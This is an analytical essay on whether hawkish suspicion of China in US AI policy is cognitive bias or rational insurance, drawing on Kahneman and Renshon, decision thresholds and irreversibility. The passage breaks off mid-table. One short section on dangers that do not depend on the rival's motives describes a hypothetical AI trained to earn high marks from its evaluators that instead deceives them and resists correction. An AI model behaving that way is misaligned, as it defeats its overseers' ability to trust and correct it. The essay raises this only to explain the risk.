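# Is a hawkish tilt in AI policy a bias or a rational response to the stakes?

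## What a hawkish tilt is, and the two ways to misjudge a rival

A hawkish tilt is a tendency to suspect a rival and to compete with it rather than cooperate. In AI policy, officials with this tilt tend to assume that the rival wants to use advanced AI against them, that it is close behind or already ahead, and that slowing down would mean losing. The term applies whether or not the tilt is justified. A government may have misjudged its rival, or it may have judged the rival correctly and decided that trust is too dangerous.

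Most of the debate is about the United States and China. Officials in either country can misjudge the other in the same ways, but critics and defenders of the tilt argue mostly about American policy documents because they are public and unusually blunt.

The argument matters more for AI than it would for an ordinary technology. Many researchers take seriously the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Some strategists think the first state to build it could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over other states. If so, a government has strong reasons to race to build advanced AI before a rival does and to fear restraint, because it might not get a second chance after trusting the wrong rival.

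### The tilt in US policy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was an early and explicit example of a hawkish tilt. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commissioners' first recommendation, out of 32, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that is as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence. They also wanted the executive branch to have multi-year authority to contract with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted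 for the report. One of them, Michael Kuiken, later told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover".

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The government's *AI Action Plan* page opens with the statement that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In a preamble that Computer Weekly quoted, President Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. Much of the plan is about removing regulation. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also has the intelligence agencies collect information on foreign AI projects. It backs research into how AI systems work and how to control them, so a hawkish tilt can coexist with some concern for safety.

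The tilt is also uneven. Janet Egan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed in its annotated *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the administration had moved from restricting American AI technology abroad to promoting it. The administration has also at times let American firms sell advanced AI chips to China.

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had shifted to whether the United States could have safety rules at all without falling behind. In September, after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump blamed such warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, Associated Press, 2026). Two months later he sounded more relaxed about rules, but he still judged them by where they would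 leave the United States relative to China. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that "I don't mind guardrails", but that he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, Reuters, 2026).

### False alarms and misses

No government can observe a rival's intentions directly. Officials have to infer them from speeches, budgets, military movements and intelligence, and they can go wrong in two ways.

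| | The rival is in fact peaceful | The rival is in fact hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials judge it peaceful** | Correct | Miss |
| **Officials judge it hostile** | False alarm | Correct |

A false alarm means treating a rival as hostile or ahead when it is not. A miss means treating a rival as peaceful or behind when it is hostile or ahead. After a false alarm, a government may spend heavily on a race that nobody else was running, drop safety rules it would have kept, and pass up an agreement that the rival would have honoured. After a miss, the rival exploits the government's restraint.

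Officials cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting how suspicious they are. If they demand less evidence before treating a rival as hostile, they will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms. Demanding more evidence has the opposite effect. Only better information reduces both errors at once. A record full of false alarms is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment on its own, because the officials may have accepted those errors to avoid worse ones.

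*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) generalises this reasoning, drawing on biology, psychology and engineering. It argues that when the truth is uncertain and one error would do more harm than the other, an effective strategy leans towards the less harmful one. For example, engineers make smoke alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because a sensor can't always distinguish toast smoke from a house fire, and missing a real fire would be far worse than an occasional false alarm.

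### What officials believe and what they do

The engineers who set the smoke alarm may know exactly how rare kitchen fires are. Similarly, someone may buy fire insurance while knowing that her house has only a tiny chance of burning down this year. Her neighbour might buy an identical policy because he is convinced, on no particular evidence, that his house is about to burn. An insurer could not tell from the two contracts which buyer had judged the risk accurately.

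This is the difference between caution and bias. Caution means choosing the safer action because one kind of mistake costs more, without changing one's estimate of the facts. Bias is an error of judgment that falls more often in one direction than the other and that the evidence does not explain. (Some researchers use "bias" more loosely. Johnson and colleagues apply the word to the smoke alarm itself, which on the narrower definition is a case of caution.)

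Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence supports a 10% chance that a rival is racing for a decisive advantage. One official puts the chance at 10% and votes for a crash AI programme because she thinks her country could not recover from wrongly trusting the rival. Her colleague puts the chance at 70% and votes the same way. She is being cautious, while he is overestimating the threat and is biased if he habitually errs in that direction. Her vote makes sense if 10% is above her action threshold, the probability of hostility above which guarding against a rival does less harm, on average, than trusting it.

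Correcting the second official's estimate might not change his vote, because he would still want the programme if he accepted the 10% figure and weighed the consequences as his colleague does. Officials can therefore exaggerate a threat and still choose a prudent policy, so their beliefs and their policy have to be judged separately. Johnson and colleagues make a related point about individuals. Overestimating the odds of success is an error of assessment, but it can still lead to the right decision when the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks. They distinguish cautious-action policies, in which a person judges the danger accurately and acts carefully, from cognitive biases, in which the judgment is skewed. They think natural selection may often have favoured skewed judgment because it takes a brain less time and effort than calculating the consequences of each error.

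Real statements usually mix belief and preference. When Trump said that he did not want to be far behind China, he was expressing a preference, which no fact about China could make false. When he said that China had no comparable restrictions, he was making a claim that others can check. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had already written in The Wire China (2025) that Chinese officials were working towards an AI law, that Chinese institutions had launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that developers had to keep their models within political red lines. People can disagree about whether those measures count as comparable restrictions in Trump's sense, but that is a disagreement about facts.

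### Intentions and capabilities

Officials can overestimate what a rival wants, what it can do, or both. Showing each mistake requires separate evidence, because a state may be hostile but weak, or strong but uninterested in a race.

The commission's 2024 report makes both kinds of judgment. On capabilities, the commissioners called the two countries "neck and neck" in critical technologies, with the lead varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. On intentions, they wrote in their introduction that China aims to displace the United States as the leading global power, and they cited large military exercises around Taiwan and violent actions against Philippine vessels. These are serious grounds for thinking China is a hostile rival in general, but they are not direct evidence of whether its leaders are trying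 to reach AGI first. The introduction mentions artificial intelligence only in a list of industries, alongside batteries and aviation, in which China seeks self-sufficiency and dominance.

Of two later assessments of China, the one that rates its own capabilities lower is more suspicious of its intentions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, found that the models perform near the frontier but that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also described China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rated Chinese developers higher, crediting them with matching Western frontier performance in 2024, but concluded that China was not racing towards AGI. They argue that its leaders mainly want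 to spread AI through the economy and that many of their advisers doubt AGI is near. A reader could accept the committee's view of Chinese capabilities and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view of Chinese intentions without contradiction.

Neither quantity is easy to measure. A rival has reasons to disguise its intentions, and AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Being "ahead" is relative, so a government can also misjudge who is ahead by misjudging its own country's capabilities. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS complained in 2025 that the United States had no standing capacity to make such comparisons for new technologies, because its intelligence agencies study foreign countries, its Commerce Department studies domestic industry, and the two rarely combine their work.

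### Dangers that do not depend on the rival's motives

The table of two errors leaves out one danger of an AI race, that the AI itself goes wrong. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. For instance, a developer might train a system to earn high marks from its evaluators and end up with one that deceives them. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Misalignment could lead to loss of control if the system were capable enough to resist correction, and this could happen to a country even if its rival were entirely peaceful.

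A second complication is that each government is reacting to the other. Writers on the subject use three models of how this can go.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation. If the AI race has this structure, a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, because winning alone is worth more to it than a shared pause. Suspicion is then beside the point. The incentives produce the race without it.

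- **Trust dilemma**, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if it will not. The older name comes from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Here beliefs about the rival decide the outcome, and a false alarm can wreck a deal that both sides wanted.

- **Security dilemma.** One state's defensive steps make another feel threatened and arm in turn. A government might build a large AI programme purely as protection, and its rival, unable to verify that, might build a larger one. Rendall and colleagues fear that the mere possibility of world dominance through superintelligence could set off an intense version of this.

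### The competing views

There are four main positions on the hawkish tilt, and some of them are compatible. The first is that people who make and influence policy systematically see more hostility or strength in a rival than the evidence supports. The second is that the tilt is a sensible precaution, because a state that could never recover from being exploited should guard against a rival even if that rival is fairly unlikely to be hostile. The third is that the tilt serves those who promote it, such as the AI companies that, in Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's account, invoke the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation. The fourth is that misalignment removes the justification for racing, because a state that reaches superintelligence first may lose control of it and gain nothing.

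## The view that the tilt is a systematic error

Researchers who see the hawkish tilt as a systematic error attribute it to ordinary human psychology. They would therefore expect to find it in any government facing a rival, whether the contest was over territory, missiles or AI.

*Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy* by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, made the argument well known. Kahneman was a psychologist who had won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on how people make decisions, and Renshon was a doctoral student at Harvard. They imagined a leader hearing from two advisers, a hawk who doubts the value of concessions and a dove who doubts the usefulness of force. When they listed the biases that psychologists had identified over 40 years, they were startled to find that all of them would help the hawk. They concluded that hawks are more persuasive than they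 deserve to be, though not that hawks are usually wrong.

Two years later Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, expanded the argument and described seven biases in detail. They also softened it slightly, saying that the biases favour hawks "almost without exception". Most of the experiments they cite had nothing to do with conflict, because they regard these biases as general features of how people think. *Hawkish Biases* does not discuss AI, so applying its list to a rival's AI programme takes some extrapolation.

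### Six of the biases, applied to AI

People tend to overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. Psychologists call these tendencies positive illusions. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when the real figure was about a third. This is partly because people neglect how good their competitors are. In an AI race, officials in both countries might expect to win. They might also assume too readily that they could control whatever their own laboratories built. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI makes it more likely that both sides will be overoptimistic, because different governments will probably reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power.

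A wargame experiment links overconfidence to aggression. Players ranked themselves against the others, and then each ran a fictional country for six rounds, choosing whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were more so than the rest, although this difference was statistically significant only among men.

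But positive illusions can't explain why an official would think a rival is ahead. Someone who overrates her own country should, if anything, underrate its rivals. The illusions may make her more willing to race, but a fear of being overtaken must have another cause.

A better candidate is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect the pressures on them. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate what the writers really believed. Readers thought people who wrote pro-Castro essays favoured Castro, even when they knew the writers had no choice of side.

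Suppose that China pours money into domestic AI chips after the United States restricts exports of its own chips. An official making this error would treat the spending as proof of a plan for dominance and overlook the restrictions that prompted it. If China then tightened its AI safety rules, the same official might decide that domestic pressure had forced it to, because the error reverses when someone we dislike does something good, and we credit the circumstances instead. Daniel Heradstveit found this pattern when he interviewed political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. Thinking harder does not necessarily help. In another study, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. This kind of brooding also tends to make people more confident in their mistaken judgments.

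People also overestimate how obvious their intentions are, a bias known as the illusion of transparency. In experiments, negotiators thought the other side understood their preferences better than it did. An American official who wants an AI lead purely for defence may assume that Chinese officials know this, and so make no effort to reassure them. When they respond with a larger programme of their own, she will see it as unprovoked. Kahneman and Renshon's example is the American advance towards the Chinese border during the Korean War.

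Loss aversion makes concessions harder. Losing something usually hurts more than gaining the same thing pleases, and most people will refuse a coin toss that would either cost them $100 or win them $200. In a well-known classroom experiment, the half of the participants who were given a coffee mug to keep valued it at $7.12, while those without a mug valued one at $3.50. In arms control, each side experiences its own cuts as losses and the other side's as gains, so an equal exchange can feel unfair to both. If the United States and China each agreed to shut down 10% of their AI data centres, officials in each country might feel that they had given up more than they received. The prospect of being cheated adds to the reluctance, because people anticipate how bitterly they would regret trusting someone who betrayed them.

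People show little loss aversion about goods they hold to trade, so a government that kept restrictions on chip exports mainly to bargain with might lift them fairly easily. Governments are unlikely to see a lead in AI as something to trade. People also adjust to gains faster than to losses. If China overtook the United States, Chinese officials might soon regard the lead as normal, while American officials still compared their position with the one they used to hold. Both governments would then be trying to avoid a loss.

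That matters because people tend to gamble when they face a loss. Most prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. Kahneman and Renshon use this to explain why the losing side in a war often fights on with little hope of success. In an AI race, a government falling behind might deploy a barely tested system or attack the leading country's data centres.

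*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes something like the second possibility. It draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over advanced AI. The facilitators concluded that the runner-up would probably feel justified in attacking. But their reason is that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, deploying a transformative AI system could look like a threat to those states' existence. A government might attack for that reason without being unusually willing to take risks, and a game with no comparison group cannot isolate a psychological cause.

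Unlike the attribution error, loss aversion and risk seeking concern what people want to avoid and how much they will risk to avoid it. An official who understood China's plans perfectly could still be prone to both. Evidence for them therefore suggests that officials may refuse good deals even when they judge China correctly, but it does little to show that officials misjudge China.

Reactive devaluation means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. American officials might reject a proposal to limit the training of large AI models if it came from China, but welcome it if it came from Britain. Some wariness would be sensible, since an adversary is likely to draft terms that favour it in ways that are hard to spot. Kahneman and Renshon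 accept that leaders have a duty to be wary of such offers, but think leaders discount them more than an unbiased observer would.

### Pseudo-certainty and the Sinai

Pseudo-certainty, the remaining bias on the list, bears most directly on arguments for racing. In a two-stage decision, people treat an outcome as certain because it would be certain if they reached the second stage, and they neglect the chance that they never will.

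Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this with a pair of choices. In the first, participants faced a game with a 75% chance of ending immediately with nothing and a 25% chance of continuing. They had to decide in advance whether to take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45 if the game continued. In the second, participants chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45.

These are the same choice, yet the majority favored a different option in each version. An 80% chance of $45 that is available only a quarter of the time is a 20% chance of $45, because 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the "sure" $30 is a 25% chance of $30.

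| | $30 option | $45 option |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of winning | 25% | 20% |
| Average winnings | $7.50 | $9.00 |
| Share choosing it in the two-stage version | 74% | 26% |
| Share choosing it in the one-stage version | 42% | 58% |

Either preference would be reasonable. Someone might accept lower average winnings for a slightly better chance of winning something. But a preference that depends on whether the first stage is described separately is hard to defend, because the odds and prizes stay the same.

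Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in an Israeli debate of the 1970s. Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in the war of 1967, and had to decide whether to return it in exchange for peace. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be immensely valuable in another war because it would keep Arab armies away from Israel's borders. They were right about that, but the Sinai would have this value only if war broke out, and returning it could make war less likely. The quantity that mattered was

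P(war and defeat) = P(war) × P(defeat if war comes).

Kahneman and Renshon hypothesize that pseudo-certainty leads people to focus on the chance of losing a war if one occurs and forget the chance of war itself. As an invented example, suppose that if Israel had kept the Sinai, it would have had a 40% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing that war, for an overall risk of defeat of 4%. Suppose that giving it up would have doubled the chance of losing a war to 20% but cut the chance of war to 10%, for an overall risk of 2%. A hawk who compared only the 10% and 20% chances of losing would have kept the Sinai, even though this doubled the overall risk of defeat.

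Israel agreed to give up the Sinai in the Camp David Accords of 1978. Kahneman and Renshon say the decades of peace that followed strongly suggest that Israeli hawks were wrong. But a risky concession can turn out well, and Kahneman and Renshon themselves warn that hindsight makes it too easy to find fault with past decisions. The example therefore illustrates the error better than it proves that the hawks committed it.

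Many arguments for racing have the same two-stage form as the Sinai example. An official may argue that if China were racing to superintelligence, the United States would badly need every month of its lead. That could be true, but it doesn't establish how likely China is to race, or whether an American crash programme would make a Chinese one more likely. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking a race. They are asking policymakers to consider the first stage, which is whether China will race at all.

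Including the first stage does not automatically favour restraint. A cautious official could multiply the two terms, which someone affected by pseudo-certainty fails to do, and still want the crash programme.

### Why bad news counts for more

Kahneman and Renshon said they had found no deep reason for the pattern in their list. Johnson and Tierney (2019) offer one in *Bad World*. They argue that bad information has a stronger effect than good information on almost everything psychologists have measured, from attention and memory to judgments of character. They call this the negativity bias and treat loss aversion as one instance of it.

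They cite a range of experiments. People can find one angry face in a crowd of happy ones faster than one happy face among angry ones. When researchers asked how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at the risk of his own, before he deserved forgiveness, the median answer was 25. In some studies, negative information had four or five times the effect of positive information.

If officials weigh evidence about China in this way, they need a lot of reassuring evidence to offset one alarming report. Johnson and Tierney note that when the Soviet Union cut its conventional forces in the 1950s and 1960s, officials in Washington did not view its motives more favourably. They also think that people tend to transfer old fears to new objects. In a 2009 survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy organisation, 69% said that the world was at least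 as dangerous for the United States as it had been during the Cold War.

Threats also seem worse when somebody intends them. In one experiment, participants found electric shocks more painful if they thought another person had given them on purpose. Johnson and Tierney argue that hostile states and terrorists command more attention than faceless dangers such as global warming. They do not extend the point to AI, but it suggests that officials might worry more about a Chinese superintelligence than about an accident with an American one, even if the two were equally dangerous.

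The obvious difficulty is that people are also overconfident. Johnson and Tierney reply that people are too gloomy about others and the world around them, but too positive about themselves. They use this combination to explain how German leaders before the First World War could be both fearful and arrogant. It also fits much AI rhetoric, in which the rival is a grave menace and victory is assured. But judging who is ahead means assessing both the rival and oneself. Fear would make the rival seem closer, overconfidence would make it seem further behind, and the theory does not predict which effect would be larger.

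Johnson and Tierney also consider whether leaders are simply being careful. Johnson was lead author of *The evolution of error*, the source of the smoke alarm comparison, so he knows the case for erring on the safe side well. He and Tierney accept that the negativity bias probably helped our ancestors survive, but see no reason to think that evolution calibrated it for modern diplomacy. They give two reasons for rejecting rational caution as an explanation of how states behave. First, sensitivity to threats is strong enough to harm states' own interests, through arms races and missed chances for reconciliation. Second, if leaders had consciously decided that inflating threats was the best strategy, the archives should contain evidence of it, but historians have found little or none.

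The archival point is less damaging than it first appears, because a cautious leader doesn't need to exaggerate. She could write in a memorandum that an attack was unlikely but that the country could not take the chance. The harm done by arms races is a better argument, although it requires estimating what the same states would have suffered if they had been more trusting.

### Whether groups correct the errors

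Governments rarely leave decisions about a rival to one person. If officials' errors were random, they might cancel out in a committee. A committee may be less help against a bias, because its members would all tend to err in the same direction.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (*International Organization*, 2022), Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues used three large experiments to test whether small groups are less prone than individuals to reactive devaluation, risk seeking in the face of losses, and the intentionality bias, which is the tendency to assume that other people do things on purpose. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals. Some groups were hierarchical and others decided as equals, but neither structure significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups did about as well as more uniform ones, though they were marginally more likely to end in disagreement.

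Given this result, critics of Kahneman and Renshon can't simply reply that individuals' biases will cancel out once a whole government is involved. A meeting of several agencies about Chinese AI could reproduce its members' errors. Government procedures may still help, though, because real committees often have expert staff, secret intelligence and weeks to deliberate, and a well-run one may assign someone to argue the other side.

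Researchers also disagree about how far officials resemble the people who usually take part in experiments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among 2,000 national security officials, notes that some studies find similar tendencies in elites and the public, others argue that officials should be less biased, and others find biases in officials that are not prominent among ordinary people. Expertise does not always prevent overconfidence. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon cited, financial analysts making predictions in their own field were as overconfident as students.

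### Does feeling powerful make a rival seem more threatening?

The political scientist John Mueller noticed that countries often overestimate the threat from weak enemies, although on the usual view of international politics a stronger country should feel safer. He suggested adding this to the list of hawkish biases. Kahneman and Renshon replied that they had no psychological explanation for it. A possible explanation from later experiments is that feeling powerful leads people to rely on gut instinct and prior beliefs, because they have less need to pay attention to others.

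In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All read that the neighbour had a 10% chance of eventually using its weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of stopping the programme with an attack. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10% chance of working. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more threatening, even though the stated danger was identical. The difference was modest, but it was larger among people who already believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

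A similar experiment with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 included a third group, whose country was much weaker than its neighbour. Compared with that group, participants leading a powerful country were more likely to think that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, more confident in their assessment, and more likely to see the situation as urgent. The largest effect was on support for an attack, but this is the least convincing sign of bias, because an attack by the powerful country had a 90% chance of success, against 5% for the weak one.

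In a supplementary experiment about a hypothetical future crisis over Taiwan, Americans who had to answer quickly were more likely to see China as a serious threat to American security and to think it had aggressive intentions towards the United States. This supports the idea that quick, intuitive thinking raises perceived threat, whatever the country's strength.

Russian elites show a similar pattern. Zimmerman, Rivera and Kalinin surveyed 245 of them in Moscow in 2020, including legislators, businesspeople, and members of the executive and the security services. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger and more influential were more likely to see the United States and NATO as threats and Ukraine as hostile. The link held when the researchers controlled for ruling-party membership, but it could still have other causes. For example, someone who trusts state television might come to believe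 both that Russia is strong and that enemies surround it.

The same association appears in 300 volumes of American documents from 1945 to 1988, which total more than 142 million words. The language of American strength is more closely associated with threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong than the language of American weakness is. These were internal papers, so their writers had less reason to perform for an audience than they would in a public speech. But an official planning how to counter a Soviet threat would naturally discuss American capabilities in the same passage. The association is therefore suggestive, and only the experiments give direct evidence that power causes the fear.

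If the effect carries over to AI, officials in the leading country might feel more threatened as they felt more powerful, and so never think their lead large enough. Rendall and colleagues report President Trump's insistence that "[w]e are leading China, and all others". The effect would weaken a common argument for racing, that a large lead would make the United States secure enough to slow down and attend to safety. Chinese officials could also feel more threatened as their country's capabilities grew.

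This theory is hard to apply to American hawks, however, because many of them say that the race is close, as the congressional commission did in 2024. An official who sincerely believes this should feel less powerful than one who thinks the United States is far ahead, so on this theory she should find China less threatening. A sense of power therefore does not easily explain alarm about a shrinking lead, though it might explain why a dominant country keeps finding new dangers.

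### Do the same biases favour doves?

Bryan Caplan, an economist who described himself as probably much more dovish than Kahneman and Renshon, still wrote for Econlib that they should have asked whether each bias on their list could also produce dovish errors. The conservative journalist Matthew Continetti had gone further in a debate about the original article. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, he argued that doves exhibit the biases just as often, because they take a rival's docility at face value just as hawks do its hostility.

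Kahneman and Renshon's own chapter provides some material for Caplan's exercise. They acknowledge that people can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as about wars. They also say that more European politicians in the 1930s should have blamed Hitler's behaviour on his character instead of excusing it as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. They argue that loss aversion contributes to a general preference for the status quo. If a working agreement to limit AI development were already in place, that preference would help the doves who wanted to keep it.

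Pseudo-certainty can also lead people to favor dovish policies. Someone might argue that both countries would be safe if they signed a treaty and complied with it, while giving little thought to whether they would comply. Nor does exaggerating a rival's strength necessarily lead to aggression. American Heritage's *Optimism in War* gives the example of George McClellan, a Union general in the American Civil War who overestimated the forces facing him and arguably prolonged the war as a result. An American official who overrated Chinese AI could likewise decide that the race was unwinnable and seek a deal.

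The direction of several biases depends on the situation, so the claim that they all favour hawks is too strong. It is most plausible when relations are already bad. The attribution error leads people to explain away good behaviour mainly when they dislike or distrust the other side, and reactive devaluation applies only to proposals from an adversary. Relations between the United States and China are bad enough for both biases to be a concern.

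Caplan also did not think the list was slanted throughout. He complained that it left out social desirability bias, the pull of opinions that sound good, which he thought would usually help hawks. It is easier to say "Let's stand up for our country" than to suggest that the other side has reasonable grievances. Robin Hanson, another economist, separately objected in Overcoming Bias' *Disagreement Case Study* that inaccurate beliefs do not necessarily lead to bad outcomes.

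### Bias on top of prudence

Kahneman and Renshon admit that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in a given decision. They ask readers to imagine an objective observer, knowledgeable but uninvolved, and claim that leaders are more hawkish than this observer would think appropriate. The observer is hypothetical, and real experts disagree too much about China's AI ambitions to be good substitutes. Kahneman and Renshon also suggest judging decisions in hindsight, but that is of little use while the outcome of the AI race is unknown.

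Kahneman and Renshon make their most important concession in the 2007 article. They say there are strong arguments for deliberately adopting a hawkish bias, and that it is "perfectly reasonable" to demand far better than even odds before trusting a dangerous adversary. On a stricter use of the word, this would be caution rather than bias. But they insist that the psychological biases operate in addition to such prudence.

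Suppose, for example, that an official's action threshold is 10%, so she will trust a Chinese promise to limit AI development only if the chance of bad faith is below that. If the evidence supports a 5% chance, she should accept the promise. If the attribution error and the negativity bias push her estimate up to 15%, she will reject it and lose an agreement that even a very cautious person would have signed. But if the evidence supports a 40% chance and she believes 60%, her bias does not change the right decision, because she should refuse in either case.

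The harm these biases do therefore depends on how far they shift officials' estimates and how close those estimates are to the threshold. The experiments show that certain errors are common and that some tend to make people more suspicious, but they measure neither quantity for AI policy. They can't show whether American officials currently put the chance of Chinese bad faith five points too high, thirty points too high, or about right.

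None of the experiments concerned AI, either. Participants judged coffee mugs, peace plans, imaginary nuclear powers and essays about Castro. The effects might be stronger for AI, because assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, which leaves officials more room to fall back on what they already believe. McDermott (2026) also argues, in the context of nuclear deterrence, that rapid technological change, biased perceptions of threat and the rise of personalist regimes are more dangerous together than any of them is alone. On the other hand, AI policy usually develops over months or years, so officials have more time to check their first impressions than they would in a military crisis.

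The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) urged policymakers to examine new claims of a technology race dispassionately, because fears about an adversary's capabilities have often been overblown and costly, but it accepted that some sprints for new military technologies are justified. Kahneman and Renshon likewise present the biases on their list only as hypotheses, which researchers should check against evidence of what decision makers believed, wanted or feared at the time. For AI, that evidence would have to include officials' private estimates of what China intends, and most of those are likely to stay secret for years.

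## The view that the tilt is sound insurance

Defenders of the hawkish tilt argue that guarding against a rival is like insuring a house, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. They can accept that officials often overrate threats, because they think missing a real threat would do far more harm than a false alarm. With AI, they add, a state might never recover from such a miss. Even Kahneman and Renshon grant that some caution of this kind is reasonable.

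### Calculating the action threshold

The action threshold depends on how harmful each error is. Let p be the probability that a rival is hostile. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, which includes the money a government wastes on guarding against a peaceful rival and the agreements it passes up. Let M be the loss from a miss, which is the extra harm a hostile rival does because the government trusted it.

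If the government guards, it pays F only when the rival is peaceful, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it trusts the rival, it pays M only when the rival is hostile, so its expected cost is p × M. Guarding is therefore cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

When a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, and the government should act on whichever possibility is more likely. When a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A government that put the chance of hostility at 10% should then guard against its rival, even though it would think the rival was very probably peaceful.

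Such a government's worries would usually prove unfounded. If it guarded against 100 such rivals, about 90 of its precautions would be unnecessary, for a total loss of 90F. If it trusted all 100, it would make only about 10 mistakes, but the total loss would be 190F.

The psychologists David Green and John Swets published a more general version of this reasoning in 1966. As Johnson and colleagues summarise it, the right threshold depends on the harm errors do, the benefits of correct decisions and the initial probabilities, and the same mathematics applies in defence, aviation and medicine.

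M is easy to overstate because it should include only the harm that guarding would prevent. An official might think that a hostile rival with superintelligence would do 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm. On those figures alone, her threshold is about 0.1%. But she might also think there is only a 20% chance that a hostile rival would develop superintelligence first if her country held back, a 50% chance that its lead would then be decisive, and a 50% chance that a crash programme would prevent this. M is then 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 50 times F, and her threshold is about 2%, which is still low but 20 times higher than before. Someone prone to pseudo-certainty would tend to leave out these probabilities.

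Guarding can also mean many different policies, and each has its own threshold. The figures in this table are only illustrative.

| Policy | Cost if the rival is peaceful | Harm prevented if the rival is hostile | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI laboratories | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| A crash AI programme | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Sabotage of the rival's data centres | 100 | 150 | 40% |

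On these numbers, an official who put the chance of hostility at 10% should support better security and the crash programme but oppose the sabotage. The insurance argument therefore can't justify hawkish policies in general, and its defenders have to argue for each policy separately.

### What irreversibility adds

The formula treats the decision as a single choice, but governments can usually choose again later, when they know more. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied the difference this makes in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that uncertainty can reduce the net benefits of an activity that harms the environment, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity.

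Their example was a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to loggers. The authorities don't yet know how much the forest will be worth to people in future. If they preserve it and find that few people care, they can still let the loggers in, but they can't get the forest back if they log it and find that many people do. Preserving it therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because it keeps both choices open until the authorities know more.

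In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies this idea to regulators, arguing that they should be willing to pay an "irreversibility premium" to keep their options open. He compares the problem to marriage, since people will go to much more trouble to stay flexible before they marry if divorce is difficult.

The same reasoning can apply to a rival's AI programme. Suppose guarding against a peaceful rival for a year causes a loss of 1 unit. Officials think there is a 4% chance that the rival is hostile, and they will know by the end of the year. Whether they should guard against it until then depends on whether they could repair the damage if they trusted it and it was hostile.

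| | Officials could repair most of the damage | Officials could not repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from trusting a hostile rival for a year | 10 | 190 |
| Expected cost of trusting | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.04 × 190 = 7.6 |
| Expected cost of guarding | 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 | 0.96 × 1 = 0.96 |
| Better choice | Trust | Guard |
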